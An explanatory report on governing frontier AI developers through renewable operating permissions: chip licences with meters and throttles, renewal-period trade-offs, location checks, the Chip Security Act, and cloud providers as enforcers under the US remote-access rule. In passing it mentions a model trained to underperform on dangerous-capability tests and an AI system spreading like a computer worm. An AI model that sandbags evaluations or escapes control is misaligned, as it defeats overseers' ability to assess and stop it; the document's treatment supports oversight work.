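# Regulating AI developers through permission to operate, compared with rules on training and model weights

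## What it means to regulate AI through permission to operate

A government can regulate the developers of advanced artificial intelligence by setting rules for the models themselves, such as how much computation a company may use to build one, which tests the model must pass and who may hold a copy. It can instead regulate whether a model runs. The company may then build what it likes, but it needs official permission, called an *operating authorisation*, to receive computing power, keep a system running or sell access to it. The state can withdraw this permission. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already need similar permissions.

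A rule of this kind can be described as a regulatory wrapper, because it applies to the developer's operations and leaves the training and the finished model unchanged. "Regulatory wrapper" is not an established term, but the literature covers parts of the idea under other names. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses *compute governance*, the use of computing power as a lever on AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes *operating licences* that a chip must hold before it will work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a *deployment licence*, which a company would need before it released a powerful model widely. The closest match in wording is *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a certificate that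 regulators, insurers and buyers could check by machine. These terms differ in scope. Compute governance, for instance, also includes subsidies for universities and registers of chips, which do not involve granting permission.

### One developer, six places to intervene

Suppose a company wants to build a leading general-purpose model. It has researchers, data and algorithms but lacks *compute*, the computing power needed to train and run a model, so it orders 100,000 specialised AI chips.

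The supply of chips is the earliest point at which a regulator can step in, and chips are easier to control than anything else the company needs. They are physical objects that officials can count, and nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one customer is using it. They also come from very few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors at over 90 per cent in 2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. A government with authority over one of these suppliers can forbid sales, as the United States did in October 2022 for Chinese buyers of the most advanced chips. The finished cluster is also hard to hide, though not impossible, because it uses so much power. An eight-chip system of that generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need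 about 128 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

Once the chips are in place, the company uses up hours of computing, either on its own machines or on machines it rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google (usually called *remote access*). A regulator can order the provider to withhold hours from any customer without a permission. It can also put the check into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a digital key (in plain terms, a *chip licence*) unlocks a set quantity of computation and the chip stops or slows when the quantity runs out.

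Now the company trains its model. A program works through an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well. This computation is measured in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second (an assumed figure, about right for chips of that generation), the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and finishes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A chip licence good for 10²⁰ operations would last about three days, so each chip would need ten in succession to complete the run.

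Rules on training apply at this stage. On the third day the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the *training-compute threshold* above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European, American and British thresholds and finds that none of them imposes any duty concerning what the finished model does when it runs. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes requiring the company to obtain a training authorisation from the regulator before the run begins. The application would include details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities will develop, and proof of agreed safety and security measures.

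The training run produces the *model weights*, the numbers that training has settled on. They are in effect a single computer file, and as Salvador points out, anyone who obtains the file is in the same position as if they had trained the model, without having paid for it. So a regulator can try to control where the company stores the file, who may receive it, and whether the company may publish it as an *open-weight model* that anybody can download and run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a technical form of this control, "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body holds the key. The company can test its model, but it cannot release or transfer it until that body agrees.

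Before selling a model, the company often has its own staff use it to write code or run experiments, which is called *internal deployment*. Running a trained model to get answers or actions is *inference*. Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference for a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training did. A cluster that spent a month training one model can therefore run a few thousand copies of it as soon as training ends, before the company has announced the model or found a customer for it. Anderljung and colleagues observed of this period that in-house use and small-scale testing blur the line between developing a model and deploying it.

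Once the company opens for business, customers send requests over the internet through a software connection called an API. The company runs the inference on its own machines and keeps the weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists API access as one of three points where a regulator could require approval, alongside training and the release of weights. A customer training a model is large, easy to identify and busy with one job for weeks, whereas inference involves a large volume of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how to carry identity checks over from training to inference.

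Some customers want the model to make payments, write to databases or change code on machines that belong to somebody else. A permission could attach to each such action, much as a bank approves each card payment. Little has been written about this approach. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration and identification for autonomous agents, which would establish whose agent is acting. Identification is needed before single actions can be approved, but it does not itself involve approving them. Serving customers and acting on outside systems together make up the model's *external operation*.

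A refusal has very different effects depending on where it falls.

| Where the regulator refuses | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Growth of the cluster | All work on chips the company already has |
| Hours of computing | Training and inference on the machines covered | Any copy of the weights on other machines |
| The training run | The new model | Every earlier model |
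| The stored weights | Release and transfer | The company's own use of the model |
| Service to customers | Sales of access | Internal deployment |
| A single outside action | That action | The model, and everything it does in-house |

Permissions over computing hours, customer service and outside actions are operating authorisations. Controls on the training run and the stored weights belong to the other family of rules, which bind the model directly. Chip supply falls between the two, because the seller loses control of a chip after the sale unless the chip needs a licence to keep working. The two families overlap elsewhere too. Refusing a company computing hours also denies it the training run, and Petrie and colleagues describe chip licences that would apply only to very large training runs. Such a licence is a training rule enforced through an operating authorisation.

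### How a permission ends

Two regulators could stand at the same gate and hold quite different powers, because permissions differ in what happens after the first yes.

The simplest form of permission is a one-off approval, in which the regulator examines a product or plan and decides once. Aircraft certification comes close. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration test a prototype on the ground and in the air, and if it passes, the company may build and sell planes of that design. A pure one-off approval gives the regulator the most leverage just before it agrees and very little afterward. Few agencies rely on it alone. The American aviation and drug regulators both put considerable effort into monitoring after approval, and the builder of a nuclear reactor needs a construction permit first and then a separate licence to operate. One-off approval does suit a training run,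 however, because the run ends.

A standing licence has no end date, but the regulator can revoke it. European banks, for example, need authorisation to do business, and supervisors can withdraw it under certain conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a similar licence for deployment, "granted and sustained" if the company shows that it meets safety standards. The state can license an activity, such as offering one particular model, or it can license the company, in which case revocation would take all of the company's products off the market.

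The remaining possibility is a permission that lapses after a fixed *renewal period*, such as a day, a quarter or a year. The company then has no permission unless the regulator has issued a new one. This type of operating authorisation is *continuous*, meaning that the regulator has to keep agreeing.

A company that misbehaves can lose its permission to operate whether the regulator revokes a standing licence or declines to renew one that expires. The two kinds of licence differ when the regulator does nothing, perhaps because the evidence about a model is ambiguous and officials cannot agree, the legislature has failed to fund the agency, or half its engineers have left for better pay. A standing licence is *default-on*, meaning the model keeps running, because stopping it takes a decision, an order and probably a court case. A lapsing licence is *default-off*, meaning the model stops unless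 the company can get somebody to act.

Procedural rules can also contain defaults that are easy to miss. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. Where a law treats an unanswered application as approved, an agency that misses the deadline approves the application by default.

For AI chips there is also an engineering argument for default-off. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and so can block a message telling it to stop. If the chip instead stops when its licence isn't renewed, the owner has nothing to block. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. This seems right, provided that nobody can forge a licence or alter the chip, but it applies only where a machine checks the licence.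 A permission that lapses only in law changes what the company may do, but its computers keep running until somebody cuts them off, as they would if the permit had been revoked.

Default-off has its own drawbacks, which depend on the renewal period. If misconduct comes to light at a random moment, the system will keep running for half a period on average and a whole period at worst. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval for compulsory updates to the software that governs their chips, and a renewal period of that length would mean an average delay of about six weeks. Cutting the period to a day nearly eliminates the delay, but it also creates 365 occasions a year on which a fault in the regulator's own office can switch off a lawful service, perhaps one that hospitals or banks depend on. To reduce that risk, a chip whose licence has expired could drop to a restricted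 mode that still permits a basic set of safe tasks, so that a missed renewal limits what the company can do without shutting it down.

### Detecting a breach and stopping it

Under any of these rules, whether it applies to the model or its operation, the regulator must be able to detect a breach and then stop the activity. These two standards correspond roughly to what Sastry and colleagues call visibility and enforcement.

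A regulator could detect some violations by the imaginary company more easily than others. If the company sells access without permission, detection is easy because it has to tell customers that it exists. If it trains a forbidden model, the regulator may know about the building and the power supply but not which computations are running inside. To find out, the regulator needs records from the owner of the data centre, or hardware that reports on its own use. If the company misuses a model in-house, there may be no outward sign.

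A rule can also meet one standard and fail the other. A government may learn from satellite images that a rival country has built a huge data centre but have no means of closing it. The opposite case matters more for operating authorisations. A chip licence that expires every month gives the regulator a very strong way to stop the company, but it does not help the regulator know when to do so. An official who has noticed nothing wrong will renew the licence.

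## The case for renewable licences on AI chips

Advocates of chip licences start from the fact that chips, unlike files, are hard to copy. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy and share them, and no official can recall the copies. Data and algorithms spread in the same way. A thief who steals a hundred chips from a data centre deprives it of those chips, and cannot make more without one of the world's few advanced chip factories.

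Sastry and colleagues break this difference down into four properties of compute. Its large-scale use is *detectable* from the chips and power required. Compute is *excludable* because a seller or government can deny a particular user access to the physical hardware, and *quantifiable* because officials can measure it and developers can report it. Its supply is *concentrated* in a few firms that others cannot quickly replace.

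All four matter to a licensing scheme. A regulator can find the big clusters, so it knows whom to license. It can refuse a user a licence and make the refusal effective. The licence can specify an amount of computing power. And the regulator needs the help of only a handful of firms to build the licence check into nearly every new AI chip. The scheme would also leave most computing unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent (one in 400,000) of all chips produced in 2023.

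Advocates also compare licences with export bans. A government with only a ban has to rely on inspections and prosecutions to find out where chips went after a sale, whereas a smuggled chip that needs a licence stops working when its allowance runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that a government that can let a chip's licence lapse after export might allow sales to customers it would otherwise turn away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* is more cautious. It warns that governments might need extremely high confidence before they relaxed existing controls, but suggests that they might at least feel less need to extend the controls to more countries.

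A licence is also less intrusive than most forms of monitoring, because the chip can measure how much computation it does without revealing the owner's code or data. That matters to companies with trade secrets, and even more to rival states that want to hold each other to an agreement without opening their laboratories to inspection. Advocates do not claim that the method is foolproof. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that makes a chip shut down or slow down in a prohibited location, and presents it as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, alongside ordinary export controls.

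The argument from copying does not cover small-scale use. A stolen copy of the weights still needs chips, so a chip licence could in principle restrict the thief as well as the developer. But one copy of a model runs on a few dozen chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from any such scheme. A licence limited to large clusters could prevent a company from training its next model or running thousands of copies of its latest one, but it would not stop someone from running a stolen copy on a few exempt servers.

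### Licence, meter and throttle

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out the basic scheme in 2024. A licence, sent as a digital message, permits a certain amount of work, a meter counts the work as the chip does it, and a throttle restricts the chip once the allowance is gone. In the RAND version, the throttle cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its performance, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that speed, a 29-day training run would take about eight years.

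Petrie worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that controls it. Its meter counts clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Every AI chip already counts these, and they correspond closely to hours of use.

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. The regulator writes a licence for each chip and signs it with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
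2. When the chip starts up, it first confirms that its firmware is genuine and then looks in its memory for a licence.
3. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, that the amount is a sensible one, that the signature is authentic, and that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has accepted before.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
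5. The meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none it refuses to compute and asks for one.

The serial number in the third step prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip has to store the last number in a form that nobody can reset to an earlier value. Petrie suggests using *eFuses*, microscopic links that a chip can burn through once and never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence uses one, a chip with a hundred spare fuses and a working life of five years can accept a new licence every 18 days on average. Weekly renewals would use up the fuses before the end of the second year.

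In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a new request containing a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that request. This uses no fuses, but the chip's owner must exchange messages with the regulator whenever the machine restarts.

Parts of this have commercial precedents. Most personal computers have a feature called Secure Boot, which prevents the machine from starting if the firmware lacks a valid signature. Intel On Demand is a closer precedent. It sold customers licences to unlock functions already built into their processors, which supports the claim that a manufacturer can sell a chip and control some of its functions afterwards by signed licence. It is a weaker precedent for regulation, because Intel's customers were paying for an extra they wanted. A government licence would control use of the whole chip, and would have to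 restrain owners who might gain a great deal by evading it.

### How long a licence should last

In the earlier example, a company with 100,000 chips completes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Each chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and the whole cluster about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

If each licence covers seven days of work and the regulator decides to stop the run just after issuing a new batch, the company can still perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before its chips halt. That is about a quarter of the run, and more than twice the training compute at which European law presumes systemic risk. Petrie's sample licence would also last a week, since it allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles and the chip is assumed to run at 1.65 billion cycles a second.

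| Renewal period | Most the cluster can do after a refusal | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Renewals per chip each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 per cent | 365 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 per cent | 52 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The whole run | 12 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Three whole runs | 4 |

A monthly licence gives the regulator almost no power over a training run that has already begun. If officials decide on the second day to refuse the next licence, the company can still finish the run under the current one.

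These figures assume that the company holds no spare licences. Petrie would like chips to store several, so that a late renewal does not interrupt lawful work, but every spare adds to what the company can do after a refusal. With two weekly licences in reserve on each chip, the figure rises from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator can limit the reserve by issuing more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones. A licence counted in clock cycles also has no expiry date. It caps the work an owner can do after a refusal, but an owner whose chips have stood idle can do that work months later.

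A shorter licence period reduces the overrun but causes more wrongful stoppages. Renewing licences weekly for 100,000 chips means issuing 5.2 million a year, and renewing them daily means issuing 36.5 million. If one licence in 100,000 fails to arrive, the company loses a chip about once a week with weekly renewal and once a day with daily renewal. Operators of large clusters can tolerate this because their chips already break down fairly often. A fault in the regulator's signing system would be more serious, since it could stop every chip at once. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the idle cluster would cost $4.8 million a day, excluding losses to customers who depend on it.

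A simple model shows how the two costs pull against each other. Let *T* be the renewal period in days. Suppose the regulator has good reason to stop the cluster *r* times a year, and each day of delay does harm worth *h*. Suppose too that a round of renewals fails with probability *q*, and that each failure costs *s*. The average delay is half a period, so the expected yearly cost is

*r·h·T*/2 + 365·*q·s*/*T*

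and it is lowest when *T* = √(730·*q·s* / (*r·h*)).

The best renewal period is about six days if one round in a thousand fails, each failure loses $4.8 million, a justified stop occurs once every ten years, and the harm, *h*, is $1 million a day. If the harm is a hundred times greater, the best period shrinks only tenfold, to around 14 hours. The weak point is *h*, because nobody knows how much harm another day of a dangerous training run would do, whereas a company can estimate the cost of an idle cluster. Someone who thinks the harm could be catastrophic will also not accept a calculation based on averages.

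### A more selective chip

Under Petrie's firmware scheme, a hospital and a weapons laboratory would both lose the use of their chips if their licences failed to arrive. Petrie and colleagues also propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *FlexHEG*, which is meant to be more selective. It would enclose each AI chip together with a second, smaller processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This *guarantee processor* could inspect the instructions and data going in and out, and block whatever breaks its rules.

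Such a processor would let a regulator apply the licence only to very large training runs, so that a missed renewal would not affect smaller jobs. It could also sign statements about the work, such as that a company trained a given model with less than a certain number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure or the model itself. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of governments acting by agreed majority. They want the whole design to be open source so that states that distrust each other could inspect it.

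The drawback of this design is its complexity. The small processor has to examine everything that passes in or out of one of the world's fastest chips, and Ansari notes that no published work has established how much this would slow the chip down. It also has to coordinate with thousands of other such processors, because a large training run is spread over many chips and no single chip handles all of it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to support only simpler rules.

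### What the meter leaves out

The meter counts clock cycles the same way whether the chip is training a language model, forecasting the weather or waiting for data. The regulator can ask about the purpose on the application form, as Petrie suggests, but cannot use the meter to check the answer.

Other meters give somewhat better clues. Kulp and colleagues list several that a chip could carry, including counters for arithmetic, data moved in and out of memory, energy use and traffic between chips. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, suggests that many of them are working on one model. Ansari reports that software using such signals from whole clusters has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers with a reason to evade detection.

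With a perfect classifier, an official could be certain that a cluster is training a large model but still not know what the model is for, which is the most important question. The computation looks much the same whether the company wants the model to find new antibiotics or new toxins, and a general-purpose model may be able to do both. The amount of compute is also a poor guide to smaller changes. Adapting a finished model to a new task typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to research that Ansari cites. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that is less than seven hours on the imaginary cluster, a small part of any weekly allowance.

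A FlexHEG chip could in theory go further by running a standard test of dangerous abilities during training and stopping the training if the model scored too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues concede that making tests robust to this is a very difficult open problem. Someone outside the chip therefore still has to decide which projects deserve a licence.

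### How much of this exists

Ansari's April 2026 study rates each component separately, sorting 20 mechanisms into four grades. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or a production system, and "near-term" mechanisms are ones engineers could build without fundamental research. Mechanisms graded "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

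| Component | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Location checks in strongly protected hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of FLOP | Requires R&D |
| Licences that the chip itself enforces | Requires R&D |
| Licences that several governments must sign | Speculative |

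The components that a renewable licence needs are therefore in the lower half of the table. Petrie's 2024 estimate was much more optimistic, with a proof of concept in three months, a sturdier version in six, and firmware on working chips within a year. It relied on public documents suggesting that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, already had the necessary security features. RAND found that the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and measures its power use.

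The two assessments are closer than they look. Petrie asked what a willing manufacturer could ship quickly, accepting that a physical attack might defeat it. Ansari wanted evidence that a mechanism works and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed. Still, about two years after Petrie wrote, Ansari found no working prototype of a hardware-enforced licence. No one has shown that a licence check would withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip, and every version of the scheme depends on that. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance in general, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

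Another difficulty is the time the plan would take. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the full mechanism, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034. Until then, factories will keep making chips without the mechanism, and the concentration of the industry, on which the plan relies, may weaken as China builds up its own production. The delay is the best argument for Petrie's firmware, whatever its faults, since a manufacturer could install it on chips that customers already own.

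### Checking where a chip is

Software location checks are closer to use. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from additional servers add more circles to the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside the area where they all overlap. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari reports, thought several dozen servers would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

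The method sets an upper limit on distance, but the limit is looser when the network is slow. Internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route, and congestion delays it further. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, so a local server can rule out China even if the reply is fairly slow. A server in Hanoi, only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about one millisecond to do the same.

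A slow reply doesn't show whether a chip is in a permitted or a forbidden place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that the regulator could treat a chip as being in a forbidden place whenever the timing doesn't rule that out. This makes the check harder to defeat, but network delays can then be mistaken for smuggling. Such false alarms are a nuisance if they only prompt a telephone call or an inspection, but if they lock the chip, they wrongly stop it from working. The report lists the rate of false alarms among the questions that still need research, along with how to check data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security.

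A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip can be at the address on its export papers while a customer in another country uses it remotely.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

American lawmakers have taken up location checks first. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025 in response to the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill's main provisions would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for advanced AI chips, manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and the department to study further safeguards.

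The committee's text is less strict than the word "verification" suggests. According to the clauses quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would have up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic visits to the buyer's premises. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that buyers can easily prepare for periodic visits and that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, but whether it applies will depend on the regulations that Commerce writes.

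In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's conduct in the same month also suggested that tracking was feasible.

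In early November Nvidia began to require cloud firms in South-East Asia to enrol their chips in a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as the single imaginary cluster described above.

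Fleet Intelligence uses the timing method. Each chip leaves the factory with a digital certificate, which it uses to sign readings of its temperature, power use, configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which credits The Register. Press accounts differ on who sees the results. Infobae reported in early November that customers need not, by default, share the location with Nvidia or the American government, whereas CafeF reports that the signed data goes to Nvidia's verification servers. Nvidia's own statement refers to customers verifying the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not made clear when the duty begins, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a cloud firm that refuses. Without a stated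 penalty, it is hard to tell how binding the duty is, although a company that needs Nvidia's next chips has an obvious reason to comply.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final version of the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed. The sources said the Act had changed little. Negotiators had not yet published the text and neither chamber had voted on the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the Act would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

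Neither the Act as reported nor Nvidia's tool contains an allowance that runs out. If a check shows that a chip has gone missing, the government can prosecute and Nvidia can refuse further sales, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. The committee's version calls for Commerce to study further safeguards. That study is the most likely opening for a renewable licence to enter American law by this route.

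## The case for licensing data centres and rented computing power

When a company rents chips, they stay in the provider's building, and the provider's staff can close the company's account in an afternoon without any new hardware. Chip licences are unlikely to take effect before 2032, but a duty on data centre owners could apply as soon as a legislature passed it.

Suppliers of computing power also know a good deal about their customers, partly because they have to bill them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should therefore use these firms, which they call *compute providers*, as intermediaries in regulating AI. Governments already require other private firms to apply rules to the customers they deal with. Airlines must keep records on passengers, check who they are and refuse to let some of them board. Banks must identify their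 customers and act against illicit payments.

### What a provider can see and do

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As *securers*, providers protect model weights and other valuable files from theft. As *record keepers*, they record how much computing power each customer uses. As *verifiers*, they check a customer's identity and some facts about its work. As *enforcers*, they limit or cut off access for customers who break the rules.

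If the imaginary company rents its 100,000 chips instead of buying them, the provider knows who is paying, how many chips the company has and for how long. It can calculate that 29 days of use allow about 10²⁶ FLOP, and officials can compare that with what the company has reported. The provider can probably also tell training from inference by the kinds of hardware signal described above.

A cloud provider cannot tell what data went into a customer's model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues say that nobody can currently verify such details without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that *confidential computing*, in which protected hardware lets a customer prove one fact about its work and keep the rest secret, will eventually make such checks possible. For now, a provider can confirm the size and type of a job but cannot independently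 tell whether the resulting model is safe.

A cloud provider can still act on somebody else's judgement. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives examples of enforcement that include refusing computing power to an unlicensed developer and refusing to run an unlicensed model. A provider might also shut down an AI system that was spreading out of control like a computer worm. In that case, unlike the others, the provider might notice the problem before any official did.

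The United States took a step towards giving cloud firms a record-keeping role in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for them to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, because a register of foreign customers would miss domestic risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

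### Making computing power depend on an audit

A safety scheme needs an auditor to judge the model, because the provider cannot. Under one possible scheme, the law would forbid providers to supply more than 10²⁵ FLOP to any project without a certificate. The company would take its safety and security plans to an approved auditor, who would issue a certificate naming the project, an amount of computing and an expiry date. The provider would check the certificate before giving the company access to the chips, then track how much computing the project used. After every 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about every six days on this cluster, the auditor would test the partly trained model and decide whether to extend the certificate. If the auditor did not extend it, the provider would pause the job and save the model.

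The same arrangement could continue after training, because a model that serves the public needs computing power every day. A computing provider could require a current certificate for as long as the model ran on more than a set number of chips. If an audit found a serious fault, the provider could reduce the model's allocation in stages so that customers such as hospitals had time to switch to another model.

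Licensing data centres and rented computing power would avoid much of the difficulty over renewal periods. A cooperative provider, unlike a hostile chip owner, will act on an order to stop, so its certificates could last a year and officials could still halt a run within hours. If the halt took six hours, the developer would complete less than 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run before it took effect, compared with 24 per cent under a weekly chip licence. If a clerical error delays a renewal, someone can also phone to resolve it before 100,000 chips shut down.

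All of this assumes the provider wants to comply. At the rent assumed earlier, $2 per chip per hour, the company's 29-day run would bring the provider $139 million in revenue, so a modest fine for ignoring violations would be a poor deterrent.

This approach also assumes that the provider and the developer are different companies, and often they are not. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI firms run their own data centres and others have exclusive partnerships with the giant cloud companies. They insist that a developer should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. A law can say this, but the manager of a company's data centres is unlikely to cut off the company's own researchers, and would probably lose the job for doing so. For these developers, the regulator would still need inspectors in the building or a lock on the chip.

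Customers can also move their work to wherever oversight is lightest, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme's success depends on adoption by many countries. The United States has one advantage, because its export law can apply to American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 it began applying that law to rented computing.

### The American remote-access rule

By late 2023 American rules prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

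The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, announced its response on 16 November 2026. It issued an *interim final rule*, which took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. The aim, according to the preamble to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to prevent certain foreign actors from using US-based computing power to threaten national security.

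The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

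The threshold is measured in *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 15,832. The "aggregate TPP" in the regulations is the sum of the ratings of all the chips concerned, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12 million. It takes fewer of the newer chips, according to calculations in the National Law Review.

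| Chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 758 chips would be a small installation. They would fit in 95 servers drawing just under a megawatt, before cooling and networking, and would cost about $13 million a year at the assumed rent. At the speed assumed for the imaginary cluster, they would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A restricted company that stayed just below the threshold at one data centre therefore could not train a leading model there in any reasonable time. But it could run perhaps 15 to 30 copies of one on 757 H100s, if each copy needs a few dozen chips.

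### What suppliers have to find out

A supplier cannot escape the rule by not asking questions. As Jones Day, a law firm, explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must also find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

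Suppose that a Japanese company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese firm. The rule can still apply, because it covers training a model for a restricted company, helping to train one, or merely providing one, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, point out in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The control on computing power therefore extends to some sales of access to finished models. It is hard to see how a data centre would measure that last kind of use, since a chip may answer requests from hundreds of customers in an hour and there is no obvious way to divide its TPP among them.

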